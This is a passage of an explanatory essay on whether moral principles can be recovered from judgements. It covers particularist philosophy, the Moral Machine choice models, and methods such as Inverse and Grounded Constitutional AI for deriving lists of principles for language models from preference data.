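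1. People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply the words to cases they have never met, and can get those cases right or wrong.
3. If the acts in the examples had nothing in common, the examples could not have taught anyone how to go on.
4. So the acts must share a pattern, even if nobody has managed to state it.

Dancy answers with an analogy to the word "and". English speakers understand "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and, to a child who is up in the middle of the night, "And what do you think you are doing?" He denies that these uses share a core meaning. Speakers learn a range of contributions the word can make, which prepares them for new uses. He thinks experience with cruelty or promises teaches the same kind of skill. We can learn from an earlier case what a feature *might* do in a new one, so we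 know to look for it, but not what it must do.

Another particularist answer is that right acts share the property of being right, and that learners pick up on this property. But learners have to detect rightness somehow, and if they do so through ordinary facts about the acts, the question of what those facts have in common remains. Tsu examines a related argument from Jackson, Pettit and Smith, that a word must apply to things because of how those things are. He concludes that this argument doesn't refute the shapeless thesis and that particularism remains viable.

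The argument from learning makes it likely that each person's judgements follow some pattern, because a finite brain produces them, but it doesn't show that the pattern is short. Guarini's small network learned to classify killings with about 800 connection weights and no stated rule, and a brain has vastly more connections. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would be right even if the shortest description of the pattern had a million conditions, but a health worker couldn't use a description that long.

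The fact that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way doesn't show that principles can capture moral judgement. It implies a true generalisation for every act, such as "any act exactly like this one in all non-moral respects is wrong". But both sides agree that such generalisations aren't principles, because they include countless irrelevant details and explain nothing.

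### Principles with conditions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that it supports particularism. Holism implies that a feature's significance depends on other features, but this dependence may be regular, in which case a principle can describe it. On their reading, Kant held that making someone happy counts in favour of an action when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Happiness is therefore a reason in only some cases, yet Kant is as committed to principles as any philosopher.

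Dancy responds that if holism is true, any principle that happens to fit all the cases is a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what moral properties are. Suppose that being good is the same as being a non-malicious pleasure. Pleasure would then be good in some cases and not in others, but the principle describing this would be no more an accident than the fact that water is H₂O.

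McKeever and Ridge are right that holism leads to particularism only if the list of conditions never ends. The promise to help a friend needed two conditions, and Dancy sees "no obvious stopping point", although he allows that people may eventually run out of counterexamples. McKeever and Ridge argue that the list must be finite, because a wise person can reliably judge the full range of new cases, and nobody could do that if the list were endless. Some critics answer that nobody is that wise, and that moral skill can fail in circumstances unlike any the person has met.

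Particularists explain a reason as something that counts in favour of an action, but they deny that any finite rule determines how reasons combine into a verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker objects that without such a rule, "counting in favour" is a metaphor with no clear meaning.

Garrett Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* describes an intermediate position, a weak particularism on which some features count for an act in some cases and against it in others, while other features always count the same way. If so, dominance is safe for some features, and the designers have to find out which. Another intermediate position, Richard Holton's, keeps principles but adds a clause, as in "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong." "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one.

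Adding "and that's it" would also improve the Andersons' driving principle, because the clause about staying in lane would no longer count against a driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian. But the machine would need a way to tell when something else matters, and it can't detect a consideration that its five features leave out.

### When contributions don't add up

In *The Additive Fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) criticises a related assumption in moral philosophy. To find out whether a factor matters, philosophers often compare two cases that differ only in that factor. In a famous pair by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. The two men seem equally bad, so some readers conclude that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself.

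Kagan objects that this conclusion assumes a factor which matters anywhere makes the same difference everywhere. The assumption would be reasonable if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor. But factors may interact. The difference between killing someone and failing to warn him about a pit may not matter if you are defending yourself against him, but may matter a great deal if he is an innocent passer-by. Such interactions are familiar outside ethics. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of mediocre footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

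The Andersons' clauses avoid the simplest form of this mistake because they don't add up weighted duties. But they use only duty differentials, and any rule that does so can fail when two features multiply each other. For example, a treatment's value might be its benefit multiplied by its chance of success, where each has a level of 0, 1 or 2.

| First treatment | Second treatment | Differentials for the first | Better treatment |
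|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit, no chance (2 × 0 = 0) | Some benefit, even chance (1 × 1 = 1) | 1, −1 | Second |
| Some benefit, even chance (1 × 1 = 1) | No benefit, certain (0 × 2 = 0) | 1, −1 | First |

Both rows have the same differentials but opposite verdicts. The Andersons avoid this example by keeping probability out of their principles, but other pairs of features might interact in the same way. MedEthEx is partly protected from this problem because each of its differentials can come from only one pair of levels. In the driving dilemma, however, a speed differential of 2 could mean slowing from far over the limit to just within it, or from slightly over to well within it.

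Dominance still holds under this kind of interaction if one applies it to the levels themselves. A preferable treatment stays preferable when its chance of success rises, because a better chance never makes a benefit worse. Dominance fails only when a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case counts against it in another.

### Pleasure taken in cruelty

The following invented cases show how such a change affects a learned principle. A robot in a care home can play music for one of two residents. One would enjoy it greatly, the other wouldn't care, and everything else is equal. The robot should play it for the one who would enjoy it.

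In the second case, a camera has recorded a carer humiliating a resident who has since died, and someone must watch the recording to identify the carer. Two residents could do this equally well, but the first would take no pleasure in watching and the second would enjoy it greatly. Many people would say the robot should ask the first. A strict hedonist like Bentham would disagree, since he counted every pleasure as good in itself, whatever its source.

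If pleasure is a single feature, the preferable action is 2 better on pleasure in the first case and 2 worse in the second. Nothing else differs, so applying dominance to the first verdict gives the wrong answer in the second case. GenEth would detect the contradiction and prompt the ethicist for a new feature. The ethicist could split pleasure into two features, with duties to maximise innocent pleasure and minimise cruel pleasure.

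| Case | Preferable action | Pleasure | Innocent pleasure | Avoiding cruel pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Play it for the resident who would enjoy it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recording | Ask the resident who wouldn't enjoy it | −2 | 0 | 2 |

After the split, neither preferable action does worse on any duty, so dominance works again. This coding decision applies McKeever and Ridge's reply to holism.

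But one split may not be enough. Ross thought that happiness should match merit. An ethicist who agrees might judge that the cruel carer's enjoyment of the music counts against playing it, even though music is an innocent pleasure. Innocent pleasure would then need splitting into deserved and undeserved pleasure, so the original feature would have become three.

The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose there are *k* features and each differential runs from −4 to 4, which gives 9ᵏ combinations. Nobody has to ask an ethicist about a combination in which one action does at least as well as the other on every duty. There are 5ᵏ combinations with no negative differential and 5ᵏ with no positive one, and both groups include the combination of all zeros. The share that needs no verdict is therefore

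(2 × 5ᵏ − 1) / 9ᵏ

| Features | Combinations | Share that needs no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100% |
| 2 | 81 | 60% |
| 3 | 729 | 34% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 19% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 11% |
| 6 | 531,441 | 6% |

Each split multiplies the number of combinations by nine and cuts this share by up to about 45 per cent. The ethicists then have more to judge, and each verdict settles a smaller share of the rest, although many of the new combinations will never occur and the rule may grow by only a clause or two.

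The designers could avoid the extra feature by giving cruel pleasure a negative score on the original scale, but they would then have to decide in advance how much innocent pleasure makes up for a given amount of cruel pleasure. The method is supposed to put that sort of question to ethicists. Either way, someone also has to decide which pleasures are cruel. Presumably it is cruel to laugh at a stranger's broken leg but not at a comedian's fall, and many cases lie between them. A particularist could say that the principle works only because somebody has already made the difficult judgement without it.

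### How far simple rules predict people's choices

Whether the splitting ever ends is partly an empirical question, and the Moral Machine offers some evidence. This online game asks players whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone, and has collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used the data to test how closely a readable model could match a neural network. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), by the same authors, extended the work to about 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians.

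Their basic model gives each side of the road a value:

*v* = Σ *uᵢlᵢ* + Σ *λₘfₘ*

Here *lᵢ* is the number of characters of type *i* on that side, such as girls, doctors or dogs, and *uᵢ* is the value of one of them. Each *fₘ* is 1 if a principle applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and *λₘ* is the principle's weight. The model starts with two principles, which penalise a side if saving it requires the car to swerve or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The probability that a player saves the left side is

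exp(*v*ₗₑfₜ) / (exp(*v*ₗₑfₜ) + exp(*v*ᵣᵢgₕₜ))

Equal values give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent.

To improve the model, Agrawal and colleagues looked for what its worst mistakes had in common and added that as a new feature. They identified the mistakes by comparing the model with the neural network's predictions rather than with the players' choices, because the largest gaps between the model and the choices were often noise. In one dilemma, 99 per cent of 649 players had the car kill four people to spare a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas only 11 to 26 per cent did.

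Suppose the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. About 78 per cent of players saved the woman. An early version of the model predicted 41 per cent, because the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle for choices between humans and animals. They also added principles for other choices, such as young against old, and let these principles interact with the crossing signal and the car's direction.

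| Model | Weights | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The two principles only | 2 | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 20 | 71.9% |
| Both | 22 | 75.6% |
| Six types of contrast added, such as humans against animals | 28 | 76.0% |
| Final model, with further contrasts and interactions | 211 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma | – | 80.4% |

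The last row is a ceiling, since players who face the same dilemma often disagree and no model can match them all. It is slightly too high, because Agrawal and colleagues calculated it from the same choices it predicts. The model with 22 weights covers about 84 per cent of the distance from a coin toss, which would be right half the time, to the ceiling. The other 189 weights, some of which duplicate each other, add only 4 percentage points. Simple rules therefore capture most of what is predictable here, and small further improvements require many more weights.

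Choosing good features mattered more than having many. Agrawal and colleagues also tried an automatic search that began with over 1,500 features, including all two-way and three-way combinations of the original ones. The resulting model had 181 features and was 75.8 per cent accurate, slightly less accurate than the model with 28. A contrast such as humans against animals depends on every character in the dilemma, so combinations of two or three characters can't express it.

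### Holism in the data

Some of the added features look like Dancy's examples. People generally favour humans over animals, but Agrawal and colleagues had to weaken this principle for criminals, for whom being human seems to count for less. In a follow-up experiment, participants saved a criminal over a dog in 63 to 78 per cent of choices, depending on the situation, compared with 79 to 91 per cent for other people.

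Another finding contradicts the idea that values add up. When a boy was crossing illegally in front of the car and an old man was on the other side, 64 per cent of players saved the boy. When a man was added to each side, only 52 per cent saved the boy's side. If values added up, adding the two men would have made no difference. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that players excuse a child who breaks the law but not an adult, who should know better. They report that a follow-up experiment confirmed the effect in three of four comparisons, but their results table shows the differences in the opposite direction. Either the column labels are swapped or the effect didn't replicate.

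These interactions fit McKeever and Ridge's position well. What a feature contributes depends on its context, but a finite list of weights describes that dependence about as accurately as a neural network. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) found little room for improvement with a more modern network. Its small transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other, has about 104,000 parameters and reached 77 per cent on a different selection of the data.

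Particularists have good reasons to be unimpressed. The game describes every dilemma with 20 types of character, a crossing signal and the car's direction, so its designers removed most of the context before anyone made a choice. Players can't learn whether the old man is a torturer or whether the driver promised to protect the girl. If moral principles have endless exceptions, a game with so few details can't reveal that. Dancy's view also allows for useful generalisations that have exceptions, so it is compatible with a model that is right 77 per cent of the time.

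The data also record what people choose, while Dancy's claim is about which considerations are actually reasons for which actions. Players favoured athletes over large people and doctors over homeless people, and a model that predicts these choices has learned a fact about the players. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their network inherits cultural biases from the preferences it learned. A readable model at least lets people see what they would be adopting. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions* (2021) argues that a network that merely predicts these choices is of little use for designing cars until someone makes its features explicit. A designer who finds a lower weight for homeless people can refuse to use that weight.

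A fairer test of particularism would use cases whose details nobody had selected in advance. If researchers kept adding such cases and soon needed no new features, that would be evidence for a finite list of them. If they needed another exception every few cases, Dancy's position would look much stronger, at least as an account of how people judge.

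## Can principles be recovered from judgements about ordinary text?

Real conversations contain details that nobody selected in advance, which makes them a harder test for learned principles than a game with 20 types of pedestrian. They also lack the coded features that MedEthEx and GenEth needed. A transcript of a sales call, for example, has no score for honesty, so someone has to read it and decide what is relevant.

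Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi address a modest version of this problem in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*. A company's code of conduct may require customer-service staff to be honest, accurate and discreet without specifying which replies would breach it. Dyoub and colleagues want to learn the missing detail from replies that someone has already judged. In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee answers that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant in this case. They count the reply as dishonest because it uses an emotive slogan to make a sale.

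The learning program receives this reply as a few logical facts: it is an answer, it contains a sensitive slogan, and it isn't relevant. From this example, two more unethical replies and two acceptable ones, the program learned the rule

unethical(*V*) ← sensitiveSlogan(*V*), not relevant(*V*), answer(*V*)

Under the rule the program finds, an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that isn't relevant. To find this rule, the program lists every permitted condition that is true of each unethical answer. It then deletes as many conditions as it can while still classifying all the examples correctly.

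By that standard, it should have deleted one more. All three unethical replies are both sensitive and irrelevant, and both acceptable replies are neither, so either condition alone would separate them. The three possible rules disagree about replies that have only one of the two properties:

| Reply | Both conditions | Sensitive slogan only | Irrelevance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's environmentally friendly", to a customer who asked about the environment | Not unethical | Unethical | Not unethical |
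| A friendly remark about the weather | Not unethical | Not unethical | Unethical |

The published rule is the most sensible of the three, but the five examples don't support it over the other two. As with MedEthEx, one or two more verdicts would be enough to choose between them.

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes a program that revises its rules as a trainer judges a chatbot's answers. The trainer first marks as unethical an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. From this one case, the program produces a rule that classes every answer as unethical. After the trainer accepts an answer backed by evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers that lack evidence. Later, the trainer rejects an answer that plays on the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, but accepts one that only plays on emotions.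 The program then adds a clause that classes spreading false beliefs as unethical.

Someone has to turn the sentences into facts before this learning can happen, and most of the ethical judgement is in deciding whether a remark is irrelevant or manipulative. Dyoub and colleagues cite other research on how to do this translation and leave testing on real chats to future work.

### From preferences to a list of principles

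A language model can read the text directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) applies one to pairwise preferences, which are records of which of two replies to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers use large numbers of these records to train and rank language models, but the records don't include the reasons for the choices. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge replies. Findeis and colleagues instead start from the judgements and look for the principles.

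They want the constitution *c*, with at most *n* principles, that maximises

agreement(*p*₀, *p*ₘ(*c*))

Here *p*₀ stands for the original preferences and *p*ₘ(*c*) for the choices that a model *M* makes when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which they match. The aim resembles Rawls's explication, a simple set of principles that reproduces people's verdicts, except that the list only has to fit as well as possible. The method has five steps:

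1. **Generate.** A language model sees one pair of replies and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for the other pairs.
2. **Group.** A second model converts each principle into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups similar principles.
3. **Sample.** The program keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
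4. **Test.** The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for one reply or the other, or answers that the principle isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the preferences, and those relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top *n*.

A vote shows which option does better but, unlike a duty differential, not by how much. The model therefore does the coding that the Andersons left to ethicists, and nobody has to set a scale.

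Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on invented preferences whose principles they knew. They built three sets of 30 pairs, each from three principles. The first set favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite replies, and the third favoured the opposite. The recovered principles often closely matched the originals. A model reproduced the preferences in the first and third sets better with the recovered principles than without them. It already preferred truthful, helpful and polite replies, so the principles could add little for the second set.

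Findeis and colleagues then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of responses that four people had each judged. They learned principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. A list of principles made little difference to how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched people's actual preferences. When the researchers reversed the preferences, a list raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed preferences from 27 to 66 per cent. With 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, agreement rose from 34 to 61 per cent.

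These are large improvements, but a judge that always chose the reply GPT-4o likes less would score about 73 and 66 per cent on the two tests. The lists therefore achieved roughly 85 per cent of what the single instruction "choose the reply you like less" could achieve if the model followed it perfectly. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance with the lists that helped GPT-4o.

The reversed preferences also show that fitting the data is no evidence that a principle is a good one, because the method recovers a preference for useless replies as readily as one for helpful replies. The gap between what people judge and what is right is wider here than it was for the Andersons' ethicists, because most of these datasets don't contain ethical verdicts. People chose the reply they thought better, often because it was clearer or more complete. A recovered list of principles can still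 expose biases. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive replies over truthful ones, and a developer would want to know about that before training a model on the data.

### What people's reasons add

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading a choice can be without the reason for it. The example comes from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compare replies and explain their choices. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies ask for clarification, but one asks the user to rephrase the concern in English. The annotator preferred the other reply because the remark about English seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might infer a principle in favour of detail, since the preferred reply is longer and names the unfamiliar words.

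Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from such explanations. A language model rewrites each one as one or more general principles. The program groups similar principles, and the model summarises the five most typical in each group. The score of a summary is

correct votes / (relevant pairs + 9)

The 9 in the denominator lowers scores most for principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on the only pair it applies to scores 1/10, or 0.1, while one that is right on 80 of the 100 pairs it applies to scores 80/109, or about 0.73.

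People's explanations of their choices can't reveal everything they care about. If neither reply is abusive, nobody will mention abuse as a reason for preferring one of them. Bell and colleagues expect that the better a model follows a principle, the less often that principle will appear in feedback on its replies. GenEth's driving cases had a similar gap, since none of them involved a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm.

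To fill the gap, Bell and colleagues add principles from PRISM, a dataset that includes a survey in which people described how AI should behave whatever its task. These statements don't refer to any pair of replies, so the program can't score them by how well they predict choices. Instead, it gives priority to those that many respondents expressed in similar terms. The final list has ten principles, five from each source.

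Bell and colleagues showed this list to 51 people, next to a list of ten that they had produced with Inverse Constitutional AI from the HelpSteer2 choices.

| Comparison | Grounded list | Inverse Constitutional AI list | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred personally | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Preferred for governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
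| More acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The published win rates leave out ties. On the last question, for example, the grounded list won 71 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, but only 49 per cent of participants rated it higher.

Another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time. They showed no significant preference for either source, and they rated the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI higher on fairness. The grounded list's advantage therefore seems to come from what it covers as a whole. All 70 written answers that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded list. These themes are much more common in the PRISM statements than in the HelpSteer2 explanations. Words related to fairness, for example, appear in 11.5 per cent of the statements and 0.7 per cent of the explanations.

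The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much people's reasons helped. The grounded list might have won because of its five general principles alone. Comparing two lists learned from the same HelpSteer2 choices, one with the explanations and one without, would separate the two effects.

Bell and colleagues also trained one version of a small language model, Mistral-7B, on each list. The two versions scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (62.4 and 62.1 per cent) and on a test of social bias. They then gave each version 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the replies from the version trained on the grounded list, and in 37 per cent of those from the other version. Principles about ethics seem to matter most when a prompt raises an ethical question, which few prompts in an ordinary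 preference dataset do.

### A list without a rule for conflicts

Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain and gets two replies, one correct but plain, the other wrong but friendly and neatly bulleted. If the principles favour correct information, a warm tone and clear formatting, one supports the correct reply and two support the wrong one. The wrong reply wins if the majority decides, but the correct reply wins if correctness takes priority.

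Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a plain list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't settle such conflicts. Ross's list of duties had the same gap, which the Andersons tried to fill with their clauses. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the language model that reads the list settles the conflicts in a way nobody can see.

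To find out how much this matters, Clifford and colleagues compared several ways of combining the same principles. They used six language models and three datasets: AlpacaEval, PRISM's conversations and Chatbot Arena, a collection of preferences from members of the public. This made 18 combinations of dataset and model. They selected the 30 principles in each list by how well a majority vote reproduced the training preferences. The table gives average agreement with people's choices on new pairs, first for lists from the original method and then for those from an improved version, ICAI+.

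| How the principles are combined | Original lists | ICAI+ lists |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |

Most differences between methods are small compared with the margins of error, which are two to three percentage points. But methods with similar scores can make different decisions. The language model and the majority vote chose the same reply only 73 per cent of the time with the original lists and 78 per cent with the ICAI+ lists, where random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time.

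The list may not be the reason the language model scored slightly higher. On AlpacaEval, the six models matched people's choices on 60 to 68 per cent of new pairs when given the original lists. Findeis and colleagues' results for reversed preferences imply that GPT-4o would match about 66 per cent without a list. A model may therefore score well by relying on its own preferences and largely ignoring the list. Using a majority vote prevents this at the final step, although a model still has to cast the votes.

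Clifford and colleagues also prove a result about how long an explicit rule must be. Suppose there are *d* principles, where *d* is odd, and each votes for reply A or reply B. A decision tree that reproduces the majority vote exactly needs at least

2^((*d* − 1)/2)

endpoints. Every endpoint that outputs A must have checked at least (*d* + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could give B the majority. Each such endpoint therefore covers at most 2^((*d* − 1)/2) of the 2^(*d* − 1) voting patterns that A wins, and dividing the second number by the first gives the minimum.

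With 29 principles, the tree needs at least 16,384 endpoints, while a fixed order of priority needs only 59. Clauses like the Andersons' would be even more numerous, because each set of 15 principles that could make up a majority would need its own clause, for a total of 77,558,760. But anyone can say in one sentence that the majority of the principles decides.

MedEthEx's verdicts were easier to express with clauses than with weights. But if people's choices between replies depend on many small considerations, adding up votes may be much simpler, and there may be no short set of clauses that captures those choices. Majority voting did at least as well as priorities and single trees, which is compatible with this possibility. The margins are too small to settle the question.

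### Repairing a principle

Many of the original method's principles were too narrow to be useful. When the language model DeepSeek v3.1 produced the list for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and was right every time. More than half of the 30 principles applied to none of the 128 test pairs, and those that did apply averaged 59 per cent accuracy. A principle such as "prefer the response with more specific hashtags" is close to a record of one past case. The original method's 10 per cent threshold would have excluded most of these principles, so some of ICAI+'s advantage may come from comparing it with a version of the original method that lacked the threshold.

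ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs. In most of the experiments, it discards a principle that is right on fewer than 55 per cent of the pairs it applies to, and keeps one that reaches 65 per cent. If the score falls in between, ICAI+ gives the language model a few pairs on which the principle succeeded and a few on which it failed, and has it rewrite the principle. It then tests the new wording like any other candidate. One of the resulting principles favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

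This resembles specialisation in inductive logic programming, where a program adds conditions to a rule that covers too much. But adding a logical condition can only remove cases from a rule's coverage, and the program can check that some part of the principle still covers the correct ones. Rewriting a sentence can make it narrower in one respect and broader in another, and can change how the model votes on pairs that the old wording got right. ICAI+ shows the model some of those pairs, but the published procedure doesn't require the new version to get them right, only to score well enough overall.

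A looser standard makes sense for this kind of data. People disagree about which reply is better, and one person may choose inconsistently, so no short list of principles will fit every choice. Rewriting the principles also seems to help. Clifford and colleagues compared the majority vote of ten rewritten principles with that of ten that had passed the same filters but had never been rewritten. The majority vote of the rewritten principles matched people's choices significantly more often.

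### Do the data single out one list?

Clifford and colleagues ran the original method on PRISM with two models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek's list included showing that one understands the user's concern, considering personal relationships and staying true to a character's traits. GPT-4o mini's list included inviting the user to say more, giving practical advice about cash flow and suggesting regular maintenance. On new pairs, the lists matched people's choices 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of the time.

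Clifford and colleagues chose this example because the scores were so close, and conclude that quite different lists can fit the same data almost equally well. Neither list may explain much, since a language model made the final decisions and could have used its own preferences. Either way, the scores aren't evidence that one list contains people's real reasons and the other doesn't. Findeis and colleagues also say that each list compresses the data in only one of several possible ways. Bell and colleagues think any attempt to work backwards from choices has this limitation, though they expect stated reasons to bring the list closer to the truth.

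Even if everyone agreed on the 30 principles, the data wouldn't determine how to combine them. Each principle can favour the first reply, favour the second, or not apply, so there are 3³⁰ (about 206 trillion) possible combinations. Clifford and colleagues had at most 800 training pairs per dataset. Most combinations will never occur, but for nearly all of them, the preferences don't determine which reply is better without a further assumption, such as that every principle has equal weight.

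The meaning of a principle also depends on which model applies it. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 60 principles from the original method. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they voted for the same reply 72 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how models interpret the words.

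But when a single model applied the same principles twice, its votes matched only about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the 28 per cent disagreement between models is therefore what one would expect from asking the same model twice. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for much of the rest. Pairs that included it agreed on 66 per cent of votes on average and the other pairs on 75 per cent, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o agreed on 80 per cent. Stronger models might interpret principles more alike, but their shared interpretation could still differ from what the annotators had in mind.

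### How cases could give a principle content

Human judges also disagree about what written principles mean. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo compares the guidance of language models with legal theories about how judges should decide cases, and asks how general a written principle should be. He reports that when Anthropic's researchers gave a model roughly the single principle of doing what is good for humanity, it avoided harm fairly well, but more specific principles gave them better control over particular behaviours. A very general principle also leaves the model to take the meaning of "good" from its training data, and its designers may not discover what meaning it has taken until it acts.

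Specific principles have a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have a core of clear applications and a fringe of doubtful ones. The people who write a rule can't settle the doubtful cases in advance, because they don't know which situations will arise or what they would want in all of them. Making the rule longer adds more words that have doubtful applications too.

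Caputo thinks judged cases can supply what a principle's wording leaves out, and describes a University of Washington project that uses them. The researchers collected legal questions from an online forum and asked legal experts which of several AI responses they preferred. The experts also identified features of a case that would change their minds, such as the user's location or the involvement of vulnerable people. A language model then wrote new versions of each case that differed in one of these features, and members of the public judged the responses. If people's judgements change when a user is 17 instead of 18, those judgements give a principle about protecting children a more definite boundary than its wording does.

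As in casuistry, someone has to decide which similarities between cases matter, and here the experts do. Caputo would instead let members of the public choose the principles and have a model generate borderline examples of each. People would then decide whether each example was an instance of the principle, for example fairness, and explain why. If people who started from different principles reached the same verdict, that verdict could guide the model without their having to agree on the reason. The members of Jonsen and Toulmin's research commission reached agreement in this way.

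Caputo also wants higher principles for settling conflicts, such as one that lets majority opinion decide most questions but not those about basic rights. These would supply part of the rule that Clifford and colleagues found missing. They would also need interpreting, so he recommends illustrating them with cases in which principles conflict.

Caputo's argument is plausible, but he reports no experiments. He wrote most of it in 2024, before anyone had used the Washington project's cases to train a language model, and he calls for tests of his proposals. Clifford and colleagues' results provide a little indirect evidence. ICAI+ uses cases to improve the wording of principles, then discards the cases. The new wording raised the accuracy of majority voting by about four percentage points, but agreement between models about how to apply a principle only rose from 72 to 73 per cent. If the wording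 can't capture what was learned from the cases, it may be better to keep a few of them next to the principle. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same principles, with and without judged examples, and measuring whether the examples make the models' votes on new cases agree more with each other and with people's verdicts.
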